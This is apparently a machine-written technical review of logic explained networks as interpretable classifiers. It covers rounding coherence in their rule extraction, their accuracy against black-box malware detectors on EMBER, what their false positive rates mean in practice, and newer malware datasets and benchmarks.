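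Anthony and colleagues write that Tailored explanations have better fidelity and lower complexity than standard ones. By the figures above, they have lower complexity only at five properties. At 25, the Tailored formula has 225 terms, more than eleven times as many as the standard one, and few people could make sense of it. These figures match lengths to methods by the order of the chart's legend. If the two methods were swapped, the claim would hold from ten properties upwards. But the legend order fits the fidelity scores better, because a formula that stays at about 20 terms while the network uses ever more properties should gradually become less faithful to the network. On that reading, the Tailored LEN gains fidelity but needs longer formulas, and the standard explanation is the only one of the three that a person could easily read at 25 properties.

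### When rounding makes rules contradict each other

Leaving out local rules is not the only way to lose fidelity. Fioravanti, Giannini and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Explanation of AI Classifiers by Categorical Explaining Functors*, examine errors that come from rounding, and Barbiero is the last-named author. Their example is a model that computes

$$f(x, y) = \min(1,\, x + y).$$

The input (0.2, 0.2) gives an output of 0.4, which rounds to "false", while (0.2, 0.4) gives 0.6, which rounds to "true". Both inputs round to (0, 0), so they have the same local explanation, $\neg x \wedge \neg y$, despite their opposite predictions, and no choice of which rules to combine can fix this.

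Fioravanti and colleagues call a model coherent if rounding its inputs first never changes its rounded answer:

$$\delta(f(x)) = \delta(f(\delta(x))),$$

where $\delta$ rounds each value to 0 or 1. The function $\min(x, y)$ satisfies this condition, and $\min(1, x+y)$ doesn't.

Coherence matters even more when one model feeds another. Suppose that $f$ outputs 0.2 for any input below 0.5, and that $g$ outputs 1 for anything above zero. Starting from 0, the chain produces 0.2 and then 1. But the rule for $f$ turns 0 into 0, because 0.2 rounds down, and the rule for $g$ also turns 0 into 0, so the combined rules predict 0 where the models produce 1. Fioravanti and colleagues prove that this can't happen if all the models are coherent. They state the result in category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how processes combine. Their "explaining functor" translates each coherent model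 into a logical formula, so that chaining the formulas of several models gives the formula for the whole chain.

Incoherent models can be repaired in two ways. One adds an extra input that separates the problem cases from the rest, and the other replaces the model's outputs in those cases with those of a coherent function. Neither repair preserves chaining by itself, so the proof treats all models with the same repaired version as equivalent and chains the repaired versions. The guarantee therefore applies to the repaired model, and if the repair changed an output, a consistent rule can still misdescribe the original network.

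They tried this with LENs on artificial data, using 1,000 test points concentrated in the difficult regions. On exclusive or, with a training penalty that encouraged coherence, the rules reached a fidelity of 94.8%. On $\min(1, x+y)$ the original rules reached 67.1% for "false" and 75.7% for "true". An extra yes/no input called $nc$, which marks the incoherent points, raised both to 83.8%. The new rule for "true" was

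$$x \vee nc.$$

However, computing $nc$ requires running the network on both the original input and the rounded one, so the formula can no longer classify new cases without the network. The marker also reveals the correct output, because for this function every incoherent point should be "true" where the rounded inputs suggest "false". Even so, the rule misses cases where only $y$ is high. The formula $x \vee y \vee nc$ would match the function exactly.

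*Categorical Explaining Functors*, a later paper by Fioravanti, Giannini and colleagues (2025), develops the same idea. In the abstract, they report significantly fewer contradictory and unfaithful explanations on two benchmarks, which are again synthetic.

The malware rules don't need this repair, because the coherence condition always holds for yes/no inputs. It can fail for text, since a word with a low TF-IDF weight can influence the network and still round to "absent". This would be easy to check by running the network on each question and on its rounded version, then counting how often the predicted tag changes. Jain and colleagues don't report such a count, so it is unclear how many of their rules rounding affects.

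## How accurate the networks are as classifiers

Both research groups also tested the LEN as a classifier. The scores are for the full network, not its global rules.

For text, Jain and colleagues compared a LEN with an almost identical ordinary neural network and with XGBoost, which builds many decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Neither of those two models explains its answers. They ran the test ten times, with different splits of the data and different starting weights. XGBoost did best on all four measures, which included precision, recall and F1, and the LEN came slightly below the ordinary network. The paper shows the results only in a chart, without exact values.

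Jain and colleagues had expected a larger drop in performance and conclude that a LEN is good enough to consider as a replacement for a black-box model. Comparing the LEN with the ordinary network is the right way to measure the effect of the LEN design, because the two networks differ in little else. The design lowers performance only slightly. A site that only wants the best tags would compare the LEN with XGBoost instead.

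### Malware detection with more and fewer properties

*Explainable Malware Detection with Tailored Logic Explained Networks* gives exact figures for detectors that use different numbers of yes/no properties. Recall is the share of malicious files that the network detects.

| Properties | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80.1% | 84.8% | 24.5% |
| 100 | 92.1% | 93.1% | 9.0% |
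| 200 | 92.3% | 92.5% | 8.0% |
| 1,000 | 92.3% | 91.2% | 6.5% |
| 2,000 | 92.3% | 92.0% | 7.4% |
| All | 87.0% | 85.7% | 11.8% |

Accuracy barely changes between 100 and 2,000 properties. The lower false positive rate with 1,000 properties is partly offset because the network misses more malware than with 100.

The final drop is odd because the network is designed to discard irrelevant inputs. Anthony and colleagues suggest that turning EMBER's entries into yes/no properties greatly increased their number and may have added noise. But noise should do less harm as the training data grow, and in another of their experiments the LEN also reached 87% with the full set of properties and only 5,000 files. Training on 600,000 files therefore brought no visible gain, which suggests that the training procedure itself works poorly with so many inputs.

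A decision tree, not the LEN, selected the most informative properties for the smaller sets before the data reached the LEN, so the 92% is the joint result of the tree's selection and the network's classification.

### Comparison with black-box models

Anthony and colleagues call the LEN competitive with black-box detectors, which reach accuracies of about 93% to 95% in their table. They took these figures from other papers and didn't rerun the models.

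Two of the figures come from *Machine Learning for Detecting Malware in PE Files* (Connors and Sarkar, 2022). PE, or "portable executable", is the Windows program format. Connors and Sarkar trained two models on 2,381 numbers per file. LightGBM, a fast method for boosted decision trees similar to XGBoost, reached an accuracy of 93.6%, and a neural network with three hidden layers reached 95.2%. The best LEN misclassifies 7.7% of files, about 60% more than the ordinary network's 4.8%.

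The table in the malware study also gives false positive rates of 6.05% for LightGBM and 4.78% for the network. Connors and Sarkar use these numbers for something else, the "inaccurate detection rate", and 4.78% is simply the network's share of wrong answers on all files, malicious and harmless. The true rates follow from their precision $p$ and recall $r$. On a test set that is half malicious, the false positive rate is

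$$f = \frac{r(1-p)}{p},$$

which gives 7.8% for LightGBM and 4.0% for the network. The correction helps the LEN against LightGBM, which raises more false alarms but catches 95.0% of the malware, against the LEN's 91.2%. It widens the LEN's gap to the ordinary network.

Another entry is for a network that reads a program's raw bytes. *Classifying Sequences of Extreme Length with Constant Memory Applied to Malware Detection* (2020) introduced the network along with a mechanism called global channel gating, which lets it interpret one part of a file in light of the rest. Encryption, for example, is more suspicious in a program that also accesses the file system. According to *Malformer* (2026), the new design raised accuracy on the 2018 edition of EMBER from 91.3% to 93.3%.

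Some of the black-box models' lead comes from inputs that a LEN can't use. Connors and Sarkar's network reached 89.5% using only a histogram of how often each byte value occurs in a file. It reached 93.4%, more than the best LEN, when information about the file's sections was added. Homola and colleagues left histogram entries out of the readable data because a figure such as the share of bytes with the value 137 means nothing to an analyst.

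The comparison may also mix two editions of EMBER. The malware study cites *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018), which describes the first edition. Connors and Sarkar used the second edition. *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (2021) explains that its makers designed that edition to be harder. The malware study's counts of 800,000 labelled and 300,000 unlabelled files don't show which edition it used, because Anderson and Roth give those totals for the first edition and Connors and Sarkar give the same ones for the second.

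If the LEN was trained on the first edition, the fair comparison is with Anderson and Roth's LightGBM model. That model detected over 98.2% of the malware with a false positive rate below 1%, which implies an accuracy of at least 98.6%. The LEN would then trail by about six points rather than one to three. Anderson and Roth call their dataset relatively "easy" because more than 40 antivirus vendors had flagged each malicious file.

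### Models trained on the same readable data

The fairest tests give other models the same kind of yes/no properties. Two such models appear in the 2025 review by Homola and colleagues, who had worked on most of the methods themselves:

| Model | Accuracy | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| LEN, 1,000 properties | 92.3% | 6.5% |
| LEN, 200 properties | 92.3% | 8.0% |
| Decision tree, 200 properties | 91.6% | 9.1% |
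| Ordinary neural network | 91.3% | 7% |

As with text, the LEN design loses little or no accuracy compared with an ordinary network on the same data. The LEN's one-point lead doesn't prove that it is better, because it trained on 600,000 files, compared with 480,000 for the ordinary network, and also benefited from the tree's selection.

In 2024 Anthony and colleagues called the LEN's results "comparable" with those of the best decision tree and better than those of most others. The 2025 review, which shares several authors with the earlier paper, reports that LENs "outperformed" decision trees. "Comparable" is the safer word because the gap is 0.7 points and the tree's score comes from an earlier study with its own split of the data.

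A tree can also be written exactly as a set of rules, an advantage that accuracy doesn't measure. Each path from its root to a leaf is a rule made of literals joined by "and". The tree's 91.6% is therefore also the accuracy of its rules, though the set is long, whereas the LEN's 92.3% is the accuracy of a network that its global rules only approximate.

The LEN's lead over concept learning is much larger. Concept learning searches for a logical description that fits the malicious files and excludes the harmless ones, usually by starting with a very general description and adding conditions. The search is so slow that the researchers used only 5,000 files. The best versions of concept learning reached 72% accuracy, and the LEN reached 87%.

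Anthony and colleagues write that the LEN won by a big margin on every metric, but their table has exceptions. One version of concept learning had a false positive rate of 3%, against the LEN's 13%, and slightly higher precision, though it caught only 29% of the malware. The baseline was also a modest one, taken from *Semantic Data Representation for Explainable Windows Malware Detection Models* (2024), which presents its experiments as a preliminary case study of whether the approach is feasible.

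Newer programs haven't eliminated the accuracy gap for malware in general. In *On the Prospects of EL and ELU Concept Learners*, Demovič, Švec and colleagues tested six algorithms on sets of 1,000 and 10,000 files and got accuracies between 63% and 75%. On WannaCry, a single family of ransomware, the best algorithm reached 94%. Three quarters of the files in that test were harmless, so labelling every file harmless would have scored 75%.

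Homola and colleagues report a similar improvement from learning one description for each of five malware families and joining the descriptions with "or". One algorithm reached an F1 score of 91% with a false positive rate of 0.24%, far below the LEN's rate. The task was easier because files from one family have much in common, and the result doesn't cover malware from other families.

Concept learning can also express conditions that the LEN's rules can't. For example, one description in the review requires at least three writable sections with non-standard names. A LEN could use that condition only if someone had already defined it as a yes/no property.

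### What analysts get from the rules

The review is less favorable to LEN explanations than the 2024 paper is. Homola and colleagues write that the global rules are often too complex and that simplifying them reduces their fidelity.

Other methods in the review pay a similar price for readable rules. Homola and colleagues extended Anchor, which normally explains single predictions, to produce rules for the whole malware class from the ordinary network. The network had an F1 score of 91% and the rules had 80%, with a false positive rate of 12%. Another model, which represents files and their properties as points in space, fell from 80% accuracy to 76% when its authors replaced it with this rule:

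$$(\neg\text{debug information} \wedge \text{process handling}) \vee (\text{executable} \wedge \text{multiple executable sections})$$

The rule is easy to read, but it flags 22% of harmless files.

Malware experts consulted for the review found many of the learned explanations, from all the methods, rather simple and less insightful than they had hoped. Their opinion is less favourable than the 2024 remarks, in which one expert found four selected LEN rules meaningful. Homola and colleagues suspect that EMBER's static data are the cause, and expect richer explanations from dynamic analysis, which runs each file in a protected environment and records what it does.

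The experts particularly liked rules with graded terms, such as "very low number of imported functions". These rules came from fuzzy concept learning, which sets the meaning of "very low" from the data. However, that method's F1 score was only about 73% on a set of 1,000 files. A LEN could also take graded properties as inputs, but rounding would turn them into yes or no in its rules.

The review also contains some indirect support for the LEN's rules. SHAP, a method that scores each input's contribution to a prediction, ranked debug information, DLL status and high-entropy sections as the three strongest influences on the ordinary network. One of the four rules the expert assessed in 2024 combines exactly these three properties.

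### What a false positive rate of 6.5% means

Half the files in the LEN's test set were malicious. On most computers, malware is far rarer, and this changes how much an alarm is worth. If a share $\pi$ of the scanned files is malicious, the probability that a flagged file really is malware is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Suppose a company scans 100,000 files and 1% of them are malicious. The LEN with 1,000 properties would catch about 912 of the 1,000 malicious files, but it would also flag 6.5% of the 99,000 harmless ones, or about 6,455 files. Roughly one in eight of its 7,367 alarms would be correct, although its precision on the test set was 93%.

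Anderson and Roth's LightGBM model shows how much a lower false positive rate helps. They report its recall at two settings, which would give these results for the same 100,000 files:

| Detector | Malware caught | False alarms | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEN, 1,000 properties | 912 | 6,455 | 12% |
| LightGBM, 1% false positives | 982 | 990 | 50% |
| LightGBM, 0.1% false positives | 930 | 99 | 90% |

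A LEN could also raise fewer false alarms if it flagged only the files it scores as most suspicious, but Anthony and colleagues don't report how much malware it would miss at a false positive rate of 1% or 0.1%. Homola and colleagues acknowledge that false positive rates of 6% to 7% are "not low" but consider them normal for real-world data. These rates are far too high for a scanner that blocks files automatically. They would matter less if the LEN only helped an analyst with files that another system had already flagged, because malware would be much more common among those.

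### Newer datasets and detectors

EMBER's files are now at least eight years old. SOREL-20M, a larger dataset of 20 million files, followed in 2020. In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) released a direct successor to EMBER, with 3.2 million files from September 2023 to December 2024. It covers Android, Linux and PDF files as well as Windows programs. A LightGBM model trained on the first 52 weeks detected 94.5% of the malware from the next 12 weeks at a 1% false positive rate.

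Joyce and colleagues also collected 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product had detected at first. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector, fell from 0.997 on the ordinary test files to 0.57 when these evasive files replaced the ordinary malware. Evasion explains most of the drop, although the rarity of malicious files can also lower this score. Only about 2% of the files in the harder test were malicious, but the same kind of model scored 0.90 on newly emerging malware families, which made up less than 1% of their test.

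Detectors also get worse with time. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) trained 30 detectors on about 600,000 files from the first edition of EMBER and tested them on programs from 2019 to 2022. Boosted trees on EMBER's features ranked first overall, but their F1 score fell from 0.99 on files from the training period to 0.78 on later ones. The score of MalConv, a network that reads raw bytes, fell from 0.99 to 0.52. Ponte and colleagues conclude that features designed by experts are still very useful. That favours the general approach of the malware LENs, which also rely on expert knowledge. However, the benchmark didn't include a LEN, and the winning trees used thousands of numbers that could not be expressed in a LEN's rules.

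Some recent detectors work on code that a program has translated from the executable file into a more readable form. *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026) summarises several. In one study, the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro classified such code with 80.1% accuracy, compared with 98.5% for XGBoost. Gemini's accuracy on samples from 2025 was only 64.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a 2025 model, so these figures don't show what current language models can do. AsmRAG, which compares a file's functions with those of known files, reached an F1 score of 96.0%.
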